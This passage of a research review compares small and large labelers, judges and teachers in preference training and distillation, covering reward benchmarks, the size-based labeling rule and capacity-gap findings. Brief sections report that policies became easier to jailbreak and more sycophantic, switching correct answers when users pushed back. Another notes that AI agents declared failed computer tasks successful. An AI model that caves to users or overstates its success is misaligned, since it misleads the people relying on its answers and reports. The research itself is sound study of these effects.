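*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) suggests how much specialization can help a small judge. Pan trained judges of 400 million parameters on public preference data and evaluated them on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. Three specialists, one per domain, averaged 86.4%, the same as a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single model of the same size trained on all three domains scored 75.6%, lower than the 78.4% averaged by specialists of only 150 million parameters. Pan notes that the comparison with other models on the leaderboard isn't direct, because these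 judges were given both answers together, while the official test gives reward models one answer at a time.

Because the gold reward model and the small labelers were all trained on preference data, they may also share biases that people don't have. Tao and Li got broadly the same result for OPT-125M against human labels with two other gold reward models, but those are reward models too. When GPT-4 compared the policies' answers on 100 prompts, the small labeler's advantage over human labels shrank to a roughly even split. With so few prompts, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. None of these extra checks compared labelers of different sizes, so that comparison rests on one reward model's scores for one policy.

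The small labeler's lead over human labels may still be partly real, because a model trained on 50,000 choices learns what they have in common, while any single human label may be a crowd worker's one-off mistake. This noise makes the human labels easier to beat.

Finally, OPT-1.3B was a weak model even in 2024. It started so far below the answers in its own training data that almost any sensible preference would improve it. A strong policy's mistakes are subtler, and the pairs that a small labeler can't confidently rank may be the ones that would still improve the policy. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges ranked answers less accurately as the answers improved.

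### Small trained judges and large prompted ones since 2025

Many newer studies make comparisons like the one between OPT-125M and GPT-4, and most measure a judge's accuracy on a benchmark. The best-known small judges come from the Chinese company Skywork. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million preference pairs. The smallest averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, about the same as prompted GPT-4o (70.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8).

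Larger models still scored higher when the training was the same. Scores for the versions built on Qwen3 rose steadily from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. But the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 scored 85.8, so changing the starting model raised the score nearly as much as using a Qwen3 model thirteen times larger. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger reward models scored higher in controlled training runs, but warns that benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning poorly.

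Liu, Zeng and colleagues used several reward models, including three from Skywork, to train the same Llama-3.1-8B policy and averaged its scores on four chat benchmarks. The policy averaged 34.4 with an older Skywork model of 27 billion parameters, 38.2 with a new one of 4 billion, and 40.9 with a new one of 8 billion. Better data outweighed a nearly sevenfold difference in size. The two new models differ in model family as well as size, so the 2.7-point gap between them can't be credited to size alone.

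Large models contributed to this success. Several strong language models labeled much of Skywork's data, guided by similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt. This human guidance was crucial. In an early version of the process, the reward model's average score reached 83 with it and leveled off around 74 to 75 without it. As with OPT-125M, the small judge was good because it had learned from people's choices, either directly or through the labels of models guided by those choices.

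How well such a judge compares with a large prompted one depends heavily on the question. The table follows one model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge built on Llama 3.1, across three benchmarks. In RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers. JudgeBench focuses on hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, math and code. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the legal test, which has 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese.

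| Test | Skywork judge (8B) | Large or reasoning model, prompted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, average | 84.1 | 79.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.7 | 88.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| RewardBench 2, math | 77.6 | 89.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| JudgeBench, average | 80.0 | 86.2 (o3-mini, high effort) |
| JudgeBench, code | 78.6 | 100 (o3-mini, high effort) |
| LegalRewardBench | 70.9 | 86.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

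The small judge beats GPT-4 on safety, where its training data covered the kind of judgment required, but falls behind when judging an answer requires working out whether it is correct. The same split appeared when Liu, Zeng and colleagues pooled the judgments of all the large models that had helped label their data. The pooled judgments beat their best reward model on the two benchmarks centered on correctness and did worse on the other five.

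The legal result shows what happens outside the training domain. Skywork's judge built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.1 there, only 2.4 points more than plain Qwen3-8B with a prompt, so training on general preferences had carried over weakly. Among prompted Qwen3 models, size clearly counted at the bottom of the range and less further up:

| Qwen3 model, prompted | Accuracy on LegalRewardBench |
| --- | --- |
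| 0.6B | 55.4 |
| 4B | 74.9 |
| 14B | 77.8 |
| 235B | 81.5 |

Dedicated reward models also judge instruction-following poorly. Wen and colleagues asked judges to rank several answers by how well each met a list of requirements, then measured agreement with the correct ranking on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.755 and a prompted Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609, while no dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2. The format probably explains part of the gap, since the prompted models checked the requirements one by one, while a reward model gives a single overall score.

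A small judge is more likely to work when the developer can collect training data for its domain. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites by having a model use them, notes that for its task a reward model with enough in-domain data can be both cheaper and more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this approach for AI agents that operate a computer, where the judge must decide from screenshots and a log whether the agent finished its task. Most existing judges were systematically too lenient, accepting failed runs that the agent had declared successful. The few reliable ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were too expensive for training at scale. The team therefore trained judges of 9 and 35 billion parameters on nearly 100,000 example verdicts, including a stage aimed at reducing leniency. These judges came close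 to the reliable models' accuracy at 30 to 60 times lower cost.

Giving a judge more information can also make up for its smaller size. When Huang and colleagues added a reference answer to each legal question, the prompted Qwen3-14B's score rose from 77.8 to 86.1, nearly matching Claude Opus 4.7's score without one.

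## Replacing the GPT-4o labeler in Tülu 3 with a rule about model size

Tao and Li's tiny labeler still had to learn from about 50,000 human choices. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replaced the labeler with a rule. They had a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer the same prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, regardless of what the answers said. The resulting model did as well on 11 benchmarks as one trained on data labeled by GPT-4o.

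The GPT-4o labels came from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published their data and methods. To make the preference data, they collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They also used answers from the model they were training, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). GPT-4o then rated the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-rated answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-rated answer became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned only from example answers.

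Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but replaced everything else. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. The table shows averages over the same 11 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, math, reasoning, code, truthfulness and instruction following.

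| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Policy's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – (many models) | 63.0 |

With the best pair, the policy ended up almost six points above the model that wrote the chosen answers. It improved even when the chosen answers came from a model 11 points worse than itself. About a third of the gain from the best pair came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat answers. The policy's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1. But its score on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite answers, also rose from 31.2 to 42.6, so the improvement was not only in style.

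### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Tülu 3's data and the new data differ in both answers and labels, so we can learn little about the labeler by comparing them. Geng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o relabel the answer pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, using Tülu 3's rating method. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the policy trained on the rule's labels.

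Replacing GPT-4o with the rule is a cleaner test than comparing OPT-125M with GPT-4, because neither GPT-4o nor the rule had learned from human choices collected for the task. The difference in size is also the most extreme possible, since the rule has no parameters.

The rule's half-point lead means little. For each dataset, the researchers tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and dataset sizes, then repeated the best setup with five random seeds and kept the best run. They followed Tülu 3's developers, who had found that results can depend on the seed. The paper doesn't report how much the five runs differed, so readers can't tell whether the lead is more than chance.

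The averages also hide that GPT-4o's labels did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.4 and the one trained on the rule's labels scored 57.7. GPT-4o's labels did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which Geng and colleagues attribute to length. GPT-4o probably favored longer answers when labeling, and the policy trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer on this benchmark, which penalizes length. A difference of 5.5 points on one of the 11 benchmarks changes the average by half a point, so AlpacaEval 2 alone could account for the rule's lead.

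The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence in this experiment that a capable labeler adds something. When the larger model repeats a myth and the smaller one gets the facts right, the rule prefers the larger model's response, while GPT-4o might prefer the correct one. But this is a single result, and the gap might be smaller with a different seed.

The rule disagreed with GPT-4o on a fifth of the pairs, but this made little difference, partly because the researchers had plenty of pairs. If GPT-4o was always right and the rule's mistakes were random, the rule would need about 2.7 times as many pairs to provide the same information, by the same arithmetic as for PaLM 2's labelers. The team had 264,806 pairs after removing duplicate prompts, so the rule's labels would be as informative as about 98,000 of GPT-4o's. Geng and colleagues found that training on a subset usually worked slightly better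 than training on everything, so losing that much information did no harm. The loss is probably even smaller if many of the disagreements were near-ties.

However, the rule works only on pairs built from two different models' answers, and someone must already know which model is better. The choice of models supplied the information that a labeler normally provides.

### How far apart the answers need to be

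To find out what makes such pairs useful, Geng and colleagues built one dataset for each of the 21 possible combinations of a larger and a smaller Qwen 2.5 model. The seven models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. A dataset's quality gap is the difference between its two models' average ratings.

Policies improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further gain. Tülu 3's own data fell on the same curve. Its gap and that of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B were both above this level, which helps explain why policies trained on the two datasets performed alike even though GPT-4o rated Tülu 3's chosen answers higher (4.44 against 3.98).

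Preference training on two datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the policy became less likely to write either answer. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the policy's own, making the rejected one less likely also discourages good behavior. A more accurate labeler would probably not have helped, because the problem was in the pairs.

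Supervised fine-tuning, where the policy imitates the chosen answers, helped only when those answers came from a model stronger than the policy, and the gains kept growing as that model's size increased to 72 billion parameters. With DPO, by contrast, better chosen answers stopped helping much once they were about as good as the policy's own. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model even beat imitation of the 72-billion-parameter one. That comparison is a little unfair to imitation, since Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from strong example answers.

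A toy experiment shows the difference between the two methods more clearly. When asked to include bold headings, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 of them on average. The researchers then trained it on answers with two or three:

| Training | Headings per answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
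| DPO, both answers have 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model toward three headings. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it then turned almost every word into a heading. Weak answers can improve a strong policy for the same reason. The policy learns how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones and can take that difference further than the chosen answers do, but the method doesn't ensure that the result is useful.

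The gap mattered when the Allen Institute updated its preference data for a later model, Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the answers brought no improvement over the old data. Pairs labeled by GPT became much more useful once the developers made sure that the chosen and rejected answers differed enough in quality. The final dataset combined these pairs with others labeled by the size rule, because the two kinds improved different benchmarks.

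### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues also proved that learning from a gap can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, and the correct label is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is an ideal vector. A model is another vector $\theta$. Its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ divided by 180°, so a higher cosine of that angle, $\alpha$, means a better model.

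Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the other's. When they agree, the chosen and rejected labels are identical and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $c$ stands for the teacher with the chosen labels and $r$ for the one with the rejected labels. The part of $v$ that points toward the ideal vector is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are.

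The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and may do harm. The theorem says that with enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student very probably improves if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle s_\perp, v_\perp\rangle > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine, $s$ is the student's vector scaled to length 1, and $\perp$ marks a vector's error, the part at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal. The second term reduces it if the difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's existing errors.

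Take teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 and a student with 0.8. Their accuracies are about 67%, 60% and 80%. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the second term is zero and

$$\kappa = 0.2 \times (1 - 0.64) = 0.072$$

So the student improves, although both teachers are clearly worse.

The size of the gain depends on how the two teachers' errors are related. If the errors are also unrelated to each other, the same geometry implies that accuracy rises from 79.5% to at most 79.6%, and training about twice as long as it takes to reach that peak returns the student to its starting accuracy. But if both teachers err in the same direction, their errors nearly cancel in $v$, and the student can reach about 88%. This may be one advantage of pairing two models from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did.

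The theorem assumes that a perfect linear model exists, the inputs are normally distributed and training stops in time. It also uses a simplified loss with no reference model. The most questionable step in applying it to language models is treating their errors as random directions. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the researchers calculate that at least 90% of random teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

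However, language models learn from much of the same text and share many misconceptions, so they aren't random draws. In the example with unrelated teachers, the signal would disappear if the cosine between $v_\perp$ and the student's own errors were only 0.12.

### Who wrote the example answers

A strong labeler may also add little because the policy has already learned from a strong model in another way. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Claude as labelers and varied which model wrote the example answers for fine-tuning before DPO.

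Preference training with GPT-4's or Claude's labels usually raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points when the examples came from the weaker GPT-3.5, but it added little or nothing when the labeler had also written the examples. Imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat imitating GPT-3.5 and then training on GPT-4's labels. The test should have favored preference training, since the same model was both labeler and evaluator.

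Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that a labeler can only rank the answers it receives. If those are all much worse than what the labeler could write, its ranking conveys far less than an example of its own would.

This fits part of the Tülu 3 result. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on human and GPT-4o answers, so GPT-4o's labels may have had less to add. Yet preference training still raised the model's average score by about six points, with or without those labels, so training on strong examples evidently doesn't always remove the benefit of preference training.

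In another of their experiments, the model being trained mattered far more than the source of the answers. They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preference pairs built from each other's answers. Changing the source of the answers changed a model's win rate by 2.6 points, about what chance could produce. When both models were trained on the same pairs, Mistral's win rate was 23.5 points higher than Llama's.

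### Every difference between the two models counts

A larger model's answers differ from a smaller one's in many ways, including safety, and the size rule rewards all of these differences. Geng and colleagues tested whether models refuse unsafe requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. Higher scores mean safer models.

| Model | Refuses unsafe requests | Resists jailbreaks |
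| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 87.4 | 57.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| After training on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| After training on Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy became easier to jailbreak because it learned to prefer the answers of the larger Qwen model, which is itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1-billion-parameter version, and the policy trained to prefer its answers still fell to 82.0. GPT-4o's labels on Tülu 3's own data did not prevent a large drop either. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are partly responsible. They don't report safety scores for the policy trained on the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o's labels, which would have shown whether a capable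 labeler helps.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, can spread in the same way. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers to factual questions with remarks like "Are you sure?" and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

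Half of Olmo 3's preference data followed the size rule, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels lowered that rate to 0.6%. Training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, which had answers from 23 models, raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

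The variety of models that wrote the answers is a more likely reason for this result than the labeler's capability. Blank and colleagues trained policies on 15 pairs of models and compared each policy's sycophancy with the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates. The ratio explained about three quarters of the variation ($R^2 = 0.76$). The policy trained on GPT-4.1's choices fit the same pattern once the researchers averaged the rates of the models that had written its chosen and rejected answers.

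A labeler that reads one pair at a time would have trouble catching this. The dataset contained no examples of a model caving in to a user's objection, and chosen answers endorsed the user's position slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the effect. Comparing how sycophantic the models are before using them to write answers would be a better safeguard than buying a stronger labeler.

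Style is a third kind of difference, and it can crowd out quality. Suppose the larger model uses a certain feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) show that someone who looks only at this feature can guess the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

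If the shares were 70% and 20%, the guess would be right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that accuracy. The researchers tried to tell chosen from rejected answers to math word problems using formatting alone. They separated the answers perfectly for one pair of models and scored 83% for another, where 50% is chance.

### When the rule did not match a judge

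Curci and colleagues also found that the size rule often works much worse than it did for Geng's team. They started from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model. A language-model judge had ranked answers from many models to create that dataset. They kept the prompts and had Qwen3-4B write new chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B write new rejected ones. Across six policies, the original data raised the average benchmark score by 2.2 points, while the new pairs lowered it by 0.4. Data from four other pairs of models also did poorly.

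Geng and colleagues had also tested the rule on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where it matched the judged data (55.0 against 54.8). Several differences might explain the conflict. Geng and colleagues preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, a pairing Curci and colleagues did not try, and they searched more widely for good training settings. Their chosen answers were also slightly shorter on average, whereas Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of cases. Length can't be the only cause, since two pairs of OLMo 2 models did badly without that pattern. The rule can probably match a judge when the developer finds a suitable pair of models and tunes the training carefully, but an arbitrary pair from one family is not enough.

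Part of the trouble comes from using only two models. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, ranked by their benchmark scores, the average gain for four policies rose from 0.4 to 1.0 points. The original data, which came from roughly the same group of models, produced a gain of 2.5 points. This gives some reason to think that the judge was worth its cost, but the answers were also new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

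The rule's accuracy also depends on the task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels on pairs of answers where only one model had reached the correct final answer. The larger model was correct in 84.5–89.1% of these pairs on tasks for AI agents, but in only about 66% on reasoning tasks. In one case, training a stronger policy to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family made the policy worse. The two search models had trained with different simulated search engines, so they may have learned different skills, which would make size a poor guide to which answer was better.

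However, even checking every final answer may add little. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on math solutions. Pairs labeled by the size rule, which ranked a 7-billion-parameter model's solution above a 3-billion-parameter model's, worked about as well as solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a checker had sorted into correct and incorrect.

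They then took solutions from a single 4-billion-parameter model and varied whether the chosen and rejected solutions were correct. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the policy's math score from 71.1% to 73.0%. The other three combinations, including preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones, also raised the score, and the lowest result was 71.9%. In this setup, judging every final answer correctly rather than incorrectly could therefore add at most 1.1 points.

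Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But even reversed labels helped, so some of the gain may have come from DPO itself, regardless of the labels. Geng and colleagues saw no such effect in a smaller experiment. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. So when two labelers lead to equal scores, training on reversed labels is a useful check. If the score is still similar, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about which labeler is better.

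## Distillation experiments in which a stronger teacher made a worse student

In the experiments so far, a larger labeler was at worst not worth its extra cost. Research on distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, suggests that a larger labeler could also make results worse. Several teams have found that beyond some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. If the same happens when a reward model learns from an AI labeler, it would help explain why much better labels have improved policies so little.

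### Better image classifiers, worse students

Much of the early evidence comes from image classification. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, to sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories. The student learned from both the correct labels and a teacher's probabilities. The teachers were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers.

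| Teacher's depth | Student's error | Teacher's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No teacher | 30.24% | – |
| 18 layers | 30.57% | 30.24% |
| 34 layers | 30.79% | 26.70% |
| 50 layers | 30.95% | 23.85% |

The student did slightly worse with each better teacher, and it did best with no teacher. But its error rate rose by only about 0.2 points at each step, and the paper gives a single error rate for each teacher, so this ordering would be weak evidence by itself.

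The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, are more reliable because the researchers repeated those experiments five times. A 16-layer student had an average error of 8.75% without a teacher and 8.30% with a teacher of 0.77 million parameters. With a larger and more accurate teacher of 3.02 million parameters, its average error was 8.76%. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points.

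Cho and Hariharan considered two explanations. The student might imitate the large teacher well but gain no accuracy from doing so, or it might be unable to imitate the teacher in the first place. To tell these apart, they counted how often student and teacher chose different categories. On test images, a 28-layer student disagreed with the smallest of four teachers 4.05% of the time and with the largest 4.81% of the time. For the 16-layer student, the figures were 6.32% and 7.01%. They concluded that small students lack the capacity to imitate large teachers. (They also tried softening the teacher's probabilities, in case large teachers were simply too confident, but the pattern remained.)

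The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. On its training images, the 16-layer student disagreed with the smallest teacher 1.70% of the time and with the largest 1.69%. If the student could not represent what the largest teacher had learned, one would expect it to disagree more with that teacher on these images too.

Weakening a large teacher improved its student. When the researchers stopped training ResNet50 early, its error was 27.01% instead of 23.85%, but its student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%. Both students had much lower error than the one in the table because the researchers had also stopped distillation partway and let the students finish training on the correct labels alone. Stopping distillation partway cut student error by about 1.6 points with each of the three teachers, far more than any choice of teacher did.

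### A medium-sized model as go-between

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found the same rise and fall with a student of two convolutional layers and teachers of 4, 6, 8 and 10. They suggest that as a teacher grows, its better predictions help the student at first, but two drawbacks eventually outweigh this benefit: the teacher becomes too complex for the student to copy, and its probabilities move closer to certainty, which leaves less information in them.

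Their remedy was a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized network that learns from the large teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, the two-layer student was 70.2% accurate without a teacher, 72.6% when it learned directly from the 10-layer teacher and 73.5% when it learned through a 4-layer assistant. The corresponding figures for a different student on ImageNet were 65.2%, 66.6% and 67.4%. The best assistants were roughly midway between teacher and student in accuracy rather than in number of layers. In all five of the paper's comparisons, students that learned directly from the large teacher still did better than students without a teacher, so the gap between teacher and student reduced the benefit of distillation here but didn't reverse it.

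Cho and Hariharan also tried placing a medium teacher between the large teacher and the small student, but it didn't help. The student's error was about 8.0% whether it learned from the large teacher directly or through the medium one. Its error fell to 7.7% when the medium teacher had never learned from the large one. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement with Mirzadeh and colleagues, who report the best test accuracy from 120 trials of each setup. Gains of less than a point could partly reflect luck in that search.

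The right teacher may also change during training. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a teacher well matched to the student at the start can become inadequate as the student improves. Some methods therefore start with a weak teacher and switch to stronger ones, for example by using copies saved at successive points in one teacher's own training.

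### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied the gap in language models on a much larger scale in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Their models ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens (word fragments) of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, on text the teacher had not seen.

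The measure of quality was cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. A cross-entropy of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%, and 2.0 to about 14%.

From 697 distillation runs, the researchers fitted a formula for the student's cross-entropy:

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\, G\, H$$

The factors $G$ and $H$ stand for

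$$G = \left[1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right]^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad H = \left(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

The first term, $L_T$, is the teacher's cross-entropy. The product $L_T^{-c_0} G H$ is how far the student ends up behind the teacher.

$H$ depends on the student's parameter count, $N_S$, and the number of tokens it trains on, $D_S$. $H$ shrinks as either grows, so an extremely capable student would match any teacher.

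$G$ produces the capacity gap. It compares the teacher's loss, $L_T$, with $\tilde L_S$, the cross-entropy the same student would reach by learning from the text without a teacher. When $L_T$ is much higher than $\tilde L_S$, $G$ makes the shortfall almost vanish. As the teacher's loss falls, the shortfall grows, and the factor $L_T^{-c_0}$ enlarges it further. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The constant $d_1 = 1.315$ sets the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde L_S$ around which the behavior changes, and $f_1$ sets how abrupt the change is.

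The formula does not include the teacher's size, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are equally good teachers if they have the same cross-entropy.

Take a student with 198 million parameters and 512 billion training tokens. Putting the paper's constants into the formula gives these results. (The teacher sizes assume 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.)

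| Teacher's size | Teacher's cross-entropy | Student's shortfall | Student's cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 2.50 | 0.02 | 2.52 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.20 | 0.22 | 2.42 |
| 7.8 billion | 2.00 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| No teacher | – | – | 2.44 |

The second teacher is 0.30 better than the first, but the shortfall grows by 0.20, so the student gains 0.10. The third teacher is 0.20 better than the second, but the shortfall grows by 0.23, so the student loses about 0.03 and does slightly worse than it would have without a teacher.

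A difference of 0.03 is barely more than the formula's error, which is up to about 1%, or 0.02 here. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw the upturn in the students they trained, so it doesn't depend on the formula. Its small size matters for the comparison with labelers, because in this example a teacher that is far too strong undoes only about a quarter of the student's previous gain.

### Learning capacity, not just size

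According to an older rule of thumb, the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues show that this is a special case, which holds when each teacher has trained on the ideal amount of data for its size. More generally, they describe the gap between teacher and student as a difference in learning capacity, which includes both the functions a model can represent and how well training can find them. In a small experiment with simple networks, they gave a teacher of fixed size more training data. The student first improved and then got worse, so a teacher can become too strong without getting larger.

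They also prove that a gap can arise in kernel regression, a much simpler kind of learning. As an invented example, suppose the correct function is a sum of 16 independent patterns, each with a weight of 1. The student can represent only the first four. For both the teacher and the student, the squared weights may add up to at most 4.

A teacher that represents only those four patterns gives each its full weight, and the student copies it exactly. Both have a squared error of 12, 1 for each missing pattern. A teacher that represents all 16 must halve every weight to stay within the limit. Its error falls to 4, but the student can copy only four of the halved weights, so the student's error rises to 13.

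The harm in this model comes from the limit on the teacher's weights. Without that limit, the better teacher would keep the first four patterns at full strength, and the student would do no worse than before. The proof therefore shows one way a gap can occur but gives little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Students that cannot copy an identical teacher

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that students fail to imitate their teachers because they are too small. They gave a student the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the two models' predictions still matched on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers enlarged the student's training set with synthetic images. When the teacher was an ensemble (several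 networks whose predictions are averaged), making the student larger barely improved the match.

Training itself was the main obstacle. In a test with smaller networks, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's final ones. The student still settled on a poor solution when the teacher's share of the blend was 25%, but it reached nearly 100% agreement when the share was 37.5%. This shows that a good solution existed but ordinary training didn't find it.

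Closer imitation also didn't always help. When teacher and student were identical, the students that matched their teacher better were less accurate on test images, but when the teacher was an ensemble, they were slightly more accurate. Both of Cho and Hariharan's explanations therefore have some support.

None of this refutes the capacity gap. Stanton and colleagues explain why students generally fall short of their teachers, not why a stronger teacher would make a student worse. But their result does mean that when students disagree more with larger teachers, this is poor evidence that the students lack capacity. Busbridge and colleagues avoid this problem by counting trouble with training as part of learning capacity, but that makes their explanation less specific.

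### Longer training and better teachers

Some capacity gaps may come from stopping training too soon. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 student to match a teacher that needed about ten times as much computation. They always showed both models the same crop of each image, blended images to create more examples, and trained for far longer than usual. On four smaller datasets, the student eventually matched the teacher. On ImageNet, where the teacher scored 83.0%, the student scored 80.3% after 300 passes through the training data and 82.3% after 9,600.

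Better teachers also produced better students. A teacher that saw higher-resolution images scored 83.7%, and its student beat the first teacher's student at every training length, finishing at 82.6%. Combining the two teachers raised the student's score to 82.8%. These results are a counterexample to the pattern of stronger teachers making worse students, but a limited one, because the two individual teachers differed by only 0.7 points.

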